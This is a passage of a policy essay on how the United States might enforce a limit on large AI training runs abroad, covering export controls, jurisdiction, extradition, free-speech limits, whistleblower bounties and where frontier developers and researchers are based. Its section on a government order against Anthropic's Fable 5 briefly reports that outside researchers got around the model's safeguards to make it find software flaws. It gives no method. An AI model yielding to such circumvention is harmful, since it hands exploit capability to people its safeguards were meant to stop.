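BIS has adapted the rule to particular targets. Its version for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, requires a licence for some foreign-made items that Huawei designed itself, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items*. In January 2025 BIS applied the same logic to AI models through the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for chips and certain model weights, or parameters, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule as covering closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS also claimed control over some weights that foreigners produced abroad, because they had used chips made with American technology.

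That is very close to what a worldwide training limit would need. But BIS soon announced that it would rescind the rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports.

Narrower controls still apply. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and to their subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Some licences for China also carry conditions that apply after delivery. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without permission, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License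 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

Congress could add a training limit to those conditions. A developer that broke it would have misused a controlled product, so prosecutors would not need to show that the developer had a listing or staff in the United States. *Out of Control* argues that the rule is increasingly in tension with domestic and international law as it expands, but that companies are unlikely to challenge it in court and win. Chinese chips may not be a safe alternative either, because BIS has warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risks violating American export controls, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note.

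But the rule only helps a country make the law, not collect fines under it. If a developer in Shenzhen refused to pay a fine, BIS could block further shipments to it but could not force it to hand over the money.

### Putting a foreigner on trial

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the particular defendant. For state courts, the Constitution requires the defendant to have "minimum contacts" with the state. In *Fuld*, the Supreme Court held that federal courts have more freedom because the federal government, unlike a state, has authority beyond the country's borders.

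How much more is unclear. After the $655.5 million award collapsed, Congress passed laws that treated the Palestinian organisations as having consented to such lawsuits if they did certain things, such as paying the families of attackers who died while harming Americans. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the 2019 version. The Court emphasised that the law named only two defendants, covered only terrorism claims and concerned conduct closely related to the United States. The justices were "wary" of approving "more attenuated assertions of jurisdiction". Even the American government had asked them not to remove every limit, since other countries might respond by putting Americans on trial.

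Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Decides Fuld v. PLO* reads the decision as requiring a "meaningful relationship to the United States". Justices Thomas and Gorsuch would have let Congress set the reach of the federal courts without that limit, but no other justice joined them.

A foreign developer that rented American servers would probably meet this standard, and so would one that accepted a training limit in a chip licence. The relationship is harder to see when a developer buys American chips third-hand, and harder still when it uses none. The government could argue that a dangerous AI system would threaten Americans wherever it was trained. If a court accepted that argument, almost any large training run in the world would qualify, and that looks like the kind of claim that made the justices wary.

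Lower courts have kept some limits. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* describes *Gligorov v. Nation of Brunei*, in which the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of racketeering claims against three companies in a dispute between foreigners about events abroad. But that was a private lawsuit, and judges might give more weight to a law Congress passed for national security.

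A simpler obstacle to criminal trials is that federal courts generally cannot begin to try a person who is absent. Prosecutors won the legal argument about Firtash, but by 2022 the court had moved his case to its "fugitive docket", where it was inactive. In a civil case, a court with jurisdiction can enter judgment against a defendant who never appears. An AI law aimed at foreigners would therefore probably have to rely on civil fines, although Extinction Bounties proposes paying bounties for convictions.

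### Collecting outside the United States

Once it had a judgment, the government could seize the developer's American bank accounts and property, and claim money that American customers owed the developer. It would need a foreign court's help to reach anything held abroad, and courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. The US Supreme Court stated this rule in 1825, in a case about a captured slave ship, and American courts apply it to foreign fines.

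Paying the money to a private informer would not get around the rule. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1893), a creditor wanted to enforce a New York judgment in Ontario. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, allowed it because the money compensated a private person for a loss. But it said that the penalties courts should refuse to enforce include those that a member of the public recovers as a "common informer". A bounty hunter who took an American AI judgment to a court in Toronto or Singapore would face more than a century of legal authority against enforcing it.

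The other way to apply pressure is to arrest people. Extradition treaties usually cover only acts that are crimes in both countries and carry at least a year in prison. A law that imposed only fines wouldn't meet the prison requirement, so Congress would have to add a prison term. It would be harder to show that the act is a crime in both countries, because training a large model is not a crime where foreign developers work. China has no extradition treaty with the United States at all, so the government would have to wait for a Chinese researcher to travel to America or to a third country willing to help.

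At the request of the United States, for example, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at Vancouver airport on 1 December 2018. American prosecutors accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that she was really accused of breaching American sanctions, which would not have been a crime in Canada. In May 2020 a Canadian judge rejected the argument because deceiving a bank is a crime in Canada too.

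Meng spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver. In September 2021 she accepted a statement of facts in an agreement with the prosecutors, who postponed the charges. She then flew home, and they later dropped the charges. She was not convicted and paid no fine. China had detained two Canadians days after her arrest and released them as she left.

An ambitious researcher might well avoid forbidden work to escape the same experience, particularly if it meant giving up conferences and family visits abroad. But the case was useless for funding bounties. It also suggests how prosecutors might meet the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries. They could not extradite a developer for the training run, but they might be able to for lying to a cloud company about who was renting the servers, because fraud is a crime almost everywhere. They would have no similar charge against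 a developer that trained openly on its own chips.

### Limits at home

The American Constitution might also prevent the government from banning some of this work. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated the code as a munition and told him he needed to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but allowed judges to consider what the code can do.

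A bounty law that punished anyone who "tried to advance AI" would therefore be hard to defend in court. It would apply to papers, lectures and published code, and an informer could collect a bounty for reporting a seminar. A limit on training runs is much easier to defend, because running thousands of chips for months is conduct, and the limit would apply whatever the developer wanted to say. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. Since then, courts have allowed the government to restrict conduct that includes some expression if the rule serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than that purpose requires.

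A compute limit would probably survive a free-speech challenge, at least if Congress could show evidence of serious danger. Developers can argue that training is how they write their software, and that a ban on large printing presses would restrict speech even if it left books alone. But governments usually restrict presses because of what people print, whereas a compute limit would be aimed at what a trained system might do. It is less clear that a ban on publishing model weights would survive. People cannot read weights as they read source code, but researchers do publish them for others to study, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether that is speech.

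Foreign developers have less protection. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Congress might therefore be able to authorise fines against a laboratory in Paris for publishing something that it could not punish Stanford for publishing. This difference in treatment would make it hard to persuade France that the law was about safety.

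The fines could also be challenged as too vague or too large. Due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids, so a deliberately vague limit might not survive. The Eighth Amendment prohibits excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 that a traveller had failed to report at the border, because the sum was grossly disproportionate to the offence. A judge might accept $1 million a day for each researcher if they believed that a training run could cause a catastrophe, but probably not if they saw the offence as only a failure to get a licence.

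### Who would have to pay

Foreign firms with large American assets are the best targets. If Congress worded the law clearly, a court could try them and the government could seize their property, unless they had already moved it. Listed companies also have a reason to settle for more than their American assets are worth, because they want to keep their investors.

If a foreign firm's only tie to the United States is its use of American chips or cloud services, the United States can write rules for those products and in many cases could probably bring the firm before a court, but it would find little to seize. Such a firm would pay only if it needed further supplies. The Chinese telecommunications company ZTE did so in 2018, when it agreed to a $1 billion penalty to regain access to American parts. The government can therefore collect money for an informer by threatening to withhold access,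 provided that it is willing to restore access afterwards. That would be hard to justify for a developer that had already trained the forbidden model.

Individuals who travel are a less reliable source of fines. Prosecutors may catch one who lands in the United States, but to have one arrested in most other countries, they would need to charge a crime such as fraud. Few researchers could pay a fine of many millions, so most of the deterrent would come from the prospect of arrest.

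The fine would pose almost no threat to a researcher who works in China on chips outside American control, does not travel abroad and keeps no money there. Congress could declare such a person liable, but an American court might not have jurisdiction, and no Chinese court would collect the debt.

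## Do rewards bring in evidence from abroad?

Even where the United States could collect a fine from a foreign developer, it would first have to prove the offence, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's own country. American investigators cannot search a data centre in Shenzhen or compel its engineers to testify. The bounty is meant to persuade people who have that evidence to hand it over. American agencies already pay foreigners for information about fraud and pollution, and a bill the Senate passed in May 2026 would pay them for information about smuggled chips.

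### Tips about fraud

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010. Anyone who volunteers original information that leads to penalties above $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. By the autumn of 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

People abroad do respond to rewards. The SEC has received tips from more than 130 countries, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). China was among the five foreign countries that sent the most in fiscal 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In September 2014 the SEC awarded more than $30 million to one person living abroad, its largest award at the time. The record is now $279 million, awarded in 2023. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it went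 to a whistleblower in the Ericsson bribery case.

Most tips earn no award, however. The SEC received about 27,000 in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. It made awards to 48 people that year and turned down 275. The SEC's report gives no figure for how many of the 48 lived abroad. It explains that the SEC wants foreign informers because staff find it harder to detect violations that happen partly in other countries, so information about them can earn a higher percentage.

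Two studies suggest that rewards change behaviour. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where an informer can often sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though healthcare may differ from those industries in other ways.

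*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) tested the SEC's programme itself. Some companies already faced paid informers before 2010, because state pension funds owned their shares and state law rewarded people who reported fraud against the state. Compared with these companies, those that faced paid informers only once the federal programme began became 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud. Neither study isolates foreign informers, so the evidence that rewards work is much stronger for American informers than for foreign ones.

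An informer also has to trust the agency to pay, perhaps years later. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* reports that the SEC's annual awards fell from about $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million and then $60 million. The SEC then rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the same outlet's *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Awards recovered to more than $88 million by August, shared among 25 people, as Whistleblower Network News later reported. In one 2025 case, the informer saved investigators a lot of work but received nothing because the SEC had collected none of the penalty. This record might discourage an engineer in Hangzhou who is deciding whether to risk prison.

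### False records in port

American ship-pollution cases are a closer precedent, because one country uses paid informers to enforce a rule that applies worldwide. The rule comes from MARPOL, a ship-pollution treaty with more than 150 member countries. Engineers must treat oily waste before discharging it and log each disposal in an oil record book. Treatment takes time and costs money, so some crews pump the waste overboard through a bypass called a "magic pipe" and falsify the record book.

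If a foreign ship does this on the high seas, punishing the discharge is mainly a matter for the country where the ship is registered. The United States usually prosecutes the false record book instead. When the ship enters an American port, its crew must have an accurate record book for the Coast Guard to inspect, and having a false one there is a crime committed in the United States. In *United States v. Jho* (2008), the Fifth Circuit appeals court let prosecutors bring this charge against the chief engineer of a foreign-flagged tanker, although the alleged discharges took place outside American waters.

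The pollution statute lets a judge give up to half of the fine to anyone whose information led to the conviction. The informer is often a junior engineer who photographs the pipe and hands the pictures to an inspector. American officials can also keep the ship from leaving until its owner posts a bond, so there is usually money to pay the fine.

In August 2013 a newly hired British engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* discovered a magic pipe in use off the English coast. He left the ship at Southampton and told the British authorities, who passed his evidence to the US Coast Guard. Princess Cruise Lines pleaded guilty and paid $40 million, the largest penalty ever for deliberate pollution by a ship, and in 2017 the judge awarded the engineer $1 million. His award was 2.5% of the penalty, well short of half, but probably much more than he would have earned by staying. The penalty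 was easy to collect because the company had its headquarters in California.

For AI, the "port" would have to be a point where a foreign developer needs American permission. The government could require any company that buys advanced chips, rents American cloud services or sells to American customers to certify the size of its largest training run anywhere in the world. A developer that hid a forbidden run would then have to lie to an American agency, and an informer could prove the lie with a single internal document. Prosecutors could charge the developer with lying without claiming authority over training in another country, and foreign courts might recognise the charge as fraud.

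Congress may be about to create some of these checkpoints. A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. The bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to a former White House official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another part of the package would have the department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. A dishonest customer would have to falsify both licence applications and inventories.

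The comparison with ships no longer holds once a developer stops dealing with the enforcing country. A ship has to bring its crew, pipes and record book to the inspector, whereas a laboratory would send a form and keep its machines at home. A laboratory with enough chips could also stop filing, and would then have made no false statement. The treaty also matters, as it did for bribery, because other governments had already agreed that dumping oil was wrong. In the *Caribbean Princess* case, the British authorities passed on the evidence themselves. China would be unlikely to do that for an engineer who had informed on one of its leading laboratories.

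### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

The nearest thing to an AI bounty in Congress is the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, or S. 1473, which would create a reward programme at BIS for reports of export-control violations. It would work like this:

1. An informer submits original information through a secure website, or anonymously, perhaps through a lawyer. Citizens of any country qualify, but federal employees doing their jobs do not, and neither do people on three American sanctions and export blacklists.
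2. Within 60 days, the Commerce Department decides whether the report is credible and, if so, opens a formal investigation.
3. If the information leads to a fine, the department may pay the informer between 10% and 30% of the amount it collects. To claim the money, the informer must have given the information under penalty of perjury and may have to reveal their identity.

Congress directed the SEC to pay awards, but the chip bill provides only that the department "may" do so, so an informer who met every condition might get nothing. Any award made would have to be at least 10%, but it would be calculated only from fines. Someone whose tip led officials to seize $100 million of smuggled chips, but not to collect a fine, would apparently have no claim.

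Compliance officers and internal auditors generally cannot collect an award unless they reported the problem inside the company at least 120 days earlier or another exception applies. Anyone who obtained the information by breaking American federal or state criminal law is also excluded. The bill does not mention foreign criminal law, so an engineer who broke Chinese secrecy law to copy a document could still receive an award.

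S. 1473 could easily become part of a law that limits AI training, though it sets no such limit itself. It covers violations of any licence that BIS issues under the export-control statute. If BIS made a training limit a condition of its chip licences, anyone who reported a breach would qualify for the same 10% to 30% reward, and Congress would not need to write a separate bounty law for AI.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved a companion bill, H.R. 6322, by 43 votes to 1, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In June the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* still listed the committee vote as the latest action. Shepardson and Freifeld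 report three chip measures in the defence bill, and the reward programme is not among them. The defence bill runs to more than 4,000 pages, so the programme could be in it without having made the news, but this seems unlikely. If Congress does not pass S. 1473 before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

IAPS, which supports the bill, acknowledges that foreign violators can be hard to penalise. Much of the smuggling appears to go through small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. If a reseller has no American presence, BIS may have to negotiate with the local government to penalise it, and the reseller may be too poor to pay a suitable fine. But IAPS also notes that many other targets are large companies with American assets, customers or bank accounts. Its best example is TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which knowingly or not made millions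 of chip components for Huawei through front companies. TSMC may face a $1 billion fine, and a 30% award would have been worth $300 million.

An independent firm, not an insider at either company, exposed the TSMC case by taking a Huawei chip apart and identifying the manufacturer. In Singapore, police acting on an anonymous tip arrested three people in March 2025 over $390 million of AI servers. IAPS treats the arrests as evidence that insiders will come forward, but they are also evidence that some people inform without any prospect of an American reward.

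Payments as large as the TSMC award would be rare. Since fiscal 2011, export-control penalties have totalled $29 million in the median year. Even if informers had prompted all of those penalties, their awards would have come to between $2.9 million and $8.7 million that year.

### Protection that stops at the border

Meng-Lin Liu, a Taiwanese citizen, worked as a compliance officer for the Chinese subsidiary of Siemens, the German engineering company. He told his superiors that he suspected colleagues of bribing officials in China and North Korea to sell medical equipment. Siemens stripped him of his duties and ended his employment. Liu later reported the matter to the SEC and sued in New York, relying on the ban on retaliation in the law that created the SEC's programme.

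In *Liu v. Siemens* (2014), the Second Circuit ruled against Liu because the employee, the employer and the relevant events were all foreign, and Congress had not said that the ban on retaliation applied abroad. Siemens' listing on an American stock exchange made no difference. A few weeks later, the SEC announced its $30 million award to an informer living abroad. It reasoned that an award depends on successful enforcement in the United States, wherever the informer is. A foreign informer can therefore collect an American award but may have no American remedy for being fired.

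S. 1473 would probably leave this gap open. It would give an informer who wins a retaliation case their old job, double back pay and legal costs, and it defines informers to include foreign citizens. But a foreign citizen might work in California, so the definition is not a clear statement that the protection applies to jobs in other countries. Congress could add such a statement, which would help employees of foreign companies with American assets but do little for those whose employers have none.

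An informer in China risks much worse than dismissal. Chinese law allows life imprisonment for passing state secrets or intelligence to foreigners, and the death penalty if the harm is especially grave. Since July 2023, the counter-espionage law has also covered documents and data that concern national security, even if they are not classified. A 2021 law forbids people in China from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement agencies without official permission. A leading AI laboratory's training logs could easily fall under all three laws.

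China also pays informers. Under rules from 2022, its Ministry of State Security offers 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) or more for the most valuable reports of threats to national security. An engineer who copied training logs to claim an American bounty would have to hide it from colleagues, who could earn a Chinese reward at much less risk by reporting the engineer.

Anonymity gives informers only limited protection. Under S. 1473, the government may have to disclose an informer's identity to the defendant once it brings a public case, and it may share the information with foreign police who give assurances of confidentiality. Even if nobody names the informer, the laboratory can probably work out who copied a document that appears in court if only five people had access to it.

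Supporters could reply that the bounty only has to tempt one person, and that some researchers already plan to emigrate. Someone already in Toronto with their family could inform fairly safely. The United States could improve the odds by offering residence permits and help with relocation, neither of which S. 1473 provides. A person who intends to stay in China is in a much worse position, and would have trouble even receiving $60 million without attracting attention. China is among the main foreign sources of SEC tips, so some people there do inform despite the danger. But exposing a company that cheats investors is less likely to look like treason than exposing a laboratory the state regards as a strategic asset.

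### False accusations

If a law offers millions of dollars for evidence against AI researchers, some people will make false accusations. The danger to innocent people depends on how the law defines the offence. Under a ban on "advancing AI", a mathematician who writes code and discusses recent papers might struggle to prove their innocence without letting strangers search their computers. A limit on training compute protects almost everybody from false accusations, because very few people have access to enough chips to break it.

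Extinction Bounties replies that informers earn nothing unless a court convicts. That should discourage people who only want money, but not a rival company, a resentful former employee or a foreign government, any of which might benefit from the investigation itself. An American laboratory could accuse a French competitor of a secret training run, and the competitor might have to show its logs to an American court to clear its name.

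The SEC limits the damage by reviewing tips before it acts on them. It can also bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards, as it did with five claimants in fiscal 2025. Under S. 1473, the Commerce Department would similarly screen reports and could ban people who had repeatedly submitted ones that were not credible. But if BIS received a tenth as many tips as the SEC, it would have to assess more than seven a day, each within 60 days. The threat of a perjury charge is also weaker against an accuser who lives abroad, for much the same reasons that a fine is.

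Hanson's original scheme has no agency to screen cases. The cost of prosecuting should deter private hunters from bringing weak cases, but a wealthy competitor could afford to bring them anyway. An agency that screens tips looks clearly better than private prosecution for handling accusations against foreign companies.

### The price of silence

An informer with good evidence can also sell it to the offender. Extinction Bounties gives the example of a laboratory that faces a $50 million fine, of which the informer would receive $10 million. The laboratory offers the informer $15 million to say nothing. If the informer accepts, they get $5 million more than the bounty and the laboratory saves $35 million. Any price between $10 million and $50 million would leave both better off.

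Bribing people to stay silent saves the laboratory less when more of them have proof. At $15 million each, silencing three people would cost $45 million, but a fourth would bring the total to $60 million, which is more than the $50 million fine. Even a single bribe would save nothing on average if there were a 70% chance that somebody else would report the run, because the laboratory would pay $15 million now and expect to lose another $35 million to the fine.

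Hanson describes further obstacles in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*. The blackmailer may be bluffing, or may be recording the conversation as evidence of guilt. The blackmailer can also demand more money later, so the offender would want to spread the payments over time. Hanson expects these problems to keep the price of silence far below the fine. But he thinks the law should prohibit these deals, along with most contact between hunters and insurers, when a fine is more than about three times the bounty. The fine in the Extinction Bounties example is five times the bounty. Under S. 1473 it would always be more than three times the award, because no award can exceed 30% of the fine.

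Paying the whole fine to the informer would remove the temptation to buy silence if the fine were the only penalty, but a foreign developer stands to lose much more than the fine. The developer in the earlier worked example had $300 million within the government's reach and would lose access worth $5 billion, while the informer's bounty was $60 million. The developer could therefore gain by paying up to $5.3 billion for silence, or 88 times the bounty. Even if the informer received the entire $300 million, the developer could easily outbid the government. The threat of losing access may make a foreign developer obey, but it also raises what a disobedient one will pay to stay hidden.

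A laboratory could discourage reporting without an obvious bribe by giving shares to the few engineers who see the training records. Those shares would lose most of their value if the United States cut the company off. Congress could make hush money a separate offence, with its own bounty for an accountant or anyone else who reported the payments. That would work reasonably well for a company with offices in California, but the United States has no practical way to stop a laboratory in Shenzhen from rewarding loyal staff, and the Chinese government would have no reason to try.

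### What an informer would have to prove

Suppose the law forbids training runs above 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second when running efficiently, so a run of that size would occupy roughly 29,000 of them for 100 days. An informer would have to prove both that the developer had chips on this scale and that it used them for one forbidden run.

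Proving that the chips exist is much like proving smuggling. The chips have serial numbers, and resellers, shippers and electricians handle them. Many of these people work outside the developer's home country and know nothing about its models. They are easier to reach and in less danger than the developer's own researchers. But their evidence would not prove the offence, since a developer can use 29,000 chips to serve customers or to train many smaller models.

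Proving how the developer used them is more like proving fraud. The evidence is in job logs, internal messages and planning documents, and perhaps a few dozen people can see enough of it to help. The SEC's experience suggests that rewards can bring such people forward when the company has American investors and the informer can live safely afterwards. It gives much less reason to expect informers from a closed laboratory whose government would treat them as spies.

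A required certificate, like the ship's record book, would make the informer's task easier. One message mentioning a run above the limit might then prove that the developer had lied, without anyone having to reconstruct the training in full. The United States could demand the certificate only from a developer that still wanted something from it.

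## How many leading AI companies and researchers are already within American reach?

A developer in California is subject to American law whether or not it agrees to be. The United States can search its offices, seize its bank accounts and arrest its executives, so a bounty regime limited to companies and people on American soil would need no extraterritorial law. Its effect would depend on how many of the leading developers and researchers are in the country.

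### Where the developers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, scores AI models on an index of capability, and every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Other measures also count the developers just behind the leaders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch's list of notable models, which includes some models for their historical significance or citations. Of the 95 listed models released in 2025, 50 had an author at an American institution, 30 at a Chinese one and five at a South Korean one. France, Canada and the United Kingdom had one each. The table groups the companies among the 20 most productive organisations by where they are headquartered.

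| Headquarters | Companies, with notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (19), Google (12), Anthropic (7), xAI (5), Meta (3), Nvidia (2) |
| China | Alibaba (11), DeepSeek (4), ByteDance (3), Moonshot (3), Z.ai (3), MiniMax (2), Ant Group (1), Baidu (1) |
| South Korea | LG AI Research (4) |

A purely domestic law would bind six of these 15 companies, including the makers of the most capable models. Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London, but the United States could fine its American parent.

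The share also depends on where the law sets its limit. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train. American companies made 26 of them. The others came from ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, and Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Only two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3, had estimates above 10^26, the limit used as an example earlier. Both companies are American, so a US law with that limit would have covered every run then estimated to exceed it.

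But such a law would have missed a Chinese model about as capable as Claude Opus 4. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, six months after Claude Opus 4, and it scored slightly higher on Epoch's index. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10^24 operations, 4% of the limit. The compute figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, so the comparison is rough. Still, a limit high enough to affect only the largest American runs may let a foreign developer reach the same capability later with much less compute.

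A domestic law that stopped the American companies would delay the next level of capability by perhaps seven months if the Chinese companies kept their usual pace. The delay could be longer, because developers in second place can learn from the leader's published methods and its models' answers, and they would have less to learn from if the leader stopped. It could also be shorter, since the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Almost all of this competition is between the United States and China, which account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models in a chart by Poleg based on Epoch's data up to August 2026.

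### The Anthropic order

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can act against a company at home. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a few trusted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

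The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

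The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised officials early access to important future models, staff to help test them and computing power for government research. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

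The government did not need a fine, a trial or a paid informer to make Anthropic obey an order that the company publicly called a misunderstanding. On 26 June OpenAI also confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. By October the government still had not published the framework behind it.

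In *Locked Down*, Leicht attributes this power to the industry's reliance on centralised infrastructure, volatile investment and the government's goodwill. But Leicht thinks the government needs the companies too, because it would lose a strategic advantage and a rising stock market if they failed. The government might therefore hesitate to impose a ban that would do the companies lasting damage.

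The order is weaker evidence about a limit on training, because it restricted who could use two finished models and left Anthropic free to train others. Officials can easily see whether a company has taken a product off the market, but they might need an informer to learn what it was training in its own data centres. A bounty law might also be steadier than an order that officials can impose in an afternoon and lift after private talks. An informer owed part of a fine would have a reason to object if officials quietly dropped the case.

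Control over American companies also did not restrict similar abilities in models made elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws that the Amazon researchers had found with Fable 5, and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the availability of such abilities elsewhere made the restriction hard to sustain. A bounty regime that stopped only American training would probably be hard to sustain for the same reason.

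### Where the researchers were born, trained and hired

The best-known data on top AI researchers come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Paulson Institute examined 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 conference, using the country of their first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that about 59% worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. Only 31% of those at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States, and 27% in China.

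By the 2022 conference, the American share had fallen to 42% and the Chinese share had risen to 28%. These figures count researchers who wrote selected papers, many of whom had nothing to do with training the largest models. The figures do suggest that the United States has lost its majority of top researchers, though it still has more than any other country.

Sheehan and Zhuang then traced the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87 who remained, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. They had stayed through visa delays, the pandemic and espionage cases against Chinese scientists, many of which collapsed.

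A country that keeps almost nine-tenths of its foreign researchers can still lose the founder of a major competitor. The ten who went to China were unusually influential. One, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot in 2023.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 people named on the first five papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They found that only 24% had ties to the United States, and 63% of those had spent just one year there. According to the Hoover Institution, which published the study, 171 of the 201 researchers whose background they could establish were at Chinese institutions and 15 were at American ones.

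An update by the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been at an American institution at some point, and this group was the most cited. Among the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, ten had never held a post outside China.

The two sets of findings are compatible because they come from different samples. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people who were already in the United States, whereas the Hoover study began with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, most of whom would live in China anyway. The Hoover figures show that a Chinese company can build a leading model with a team that is mostly out of American reach, but because of how the sample was chosen, they can't show that Chinese researchers usually leave America. American training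 probably helped some of the company's best people, but the United States can't withdraw that training now.

### Residents, applicants and visitors

American power over a researcher depends on what that person wants from the country, and residents have the most to lose. Courts can take their savings, homes and wages, and the police can arrest them. A bounty regime would work on them much as its supporters describe, and their colleagues could report them without fearing a foreign security service.

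America's main power over people who hope to study or work there is to refuse them a visa. A refusal raises no money to pay an informer. The threat of refusal also deters only those who want to come, and their number appears to be falling. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year. These figures leave out China. The United States still gained about 26 more people a month than it lost in 2025, down from a peak of about 325 in 2022.

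Refusing visas could also backfire. If the United States banned a young engineer for working on a forbidden model, the engineer would probably stay in China and work on the next one. The Hoover Institution warns that visa restrictions on Chinese students might speed up China's own training of researchers and reduce American influence.

Visitors have the least at stake. A researcher who comes to America once a year for a conference risks arrest, but can avoid it by watching the talks online. The threat might damage a career that depends on American collaborators, but it would mean little to someone whose employer, co-authors and family are all in Hangzhou.

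### Does the law affect only a few thousand people?

Extinction Bounties estimates that the law would affect a few thousand researchers, which is plausible if it covers only people who train frontier models. DeepSeek's seven papers name 356 authors. If each of the 15 companies in the table had a team of that size, the total would be about 5,300 researchers, about 2,100 of them at American companies. Some American teams are probably larger, which would raise both the total and the American share.

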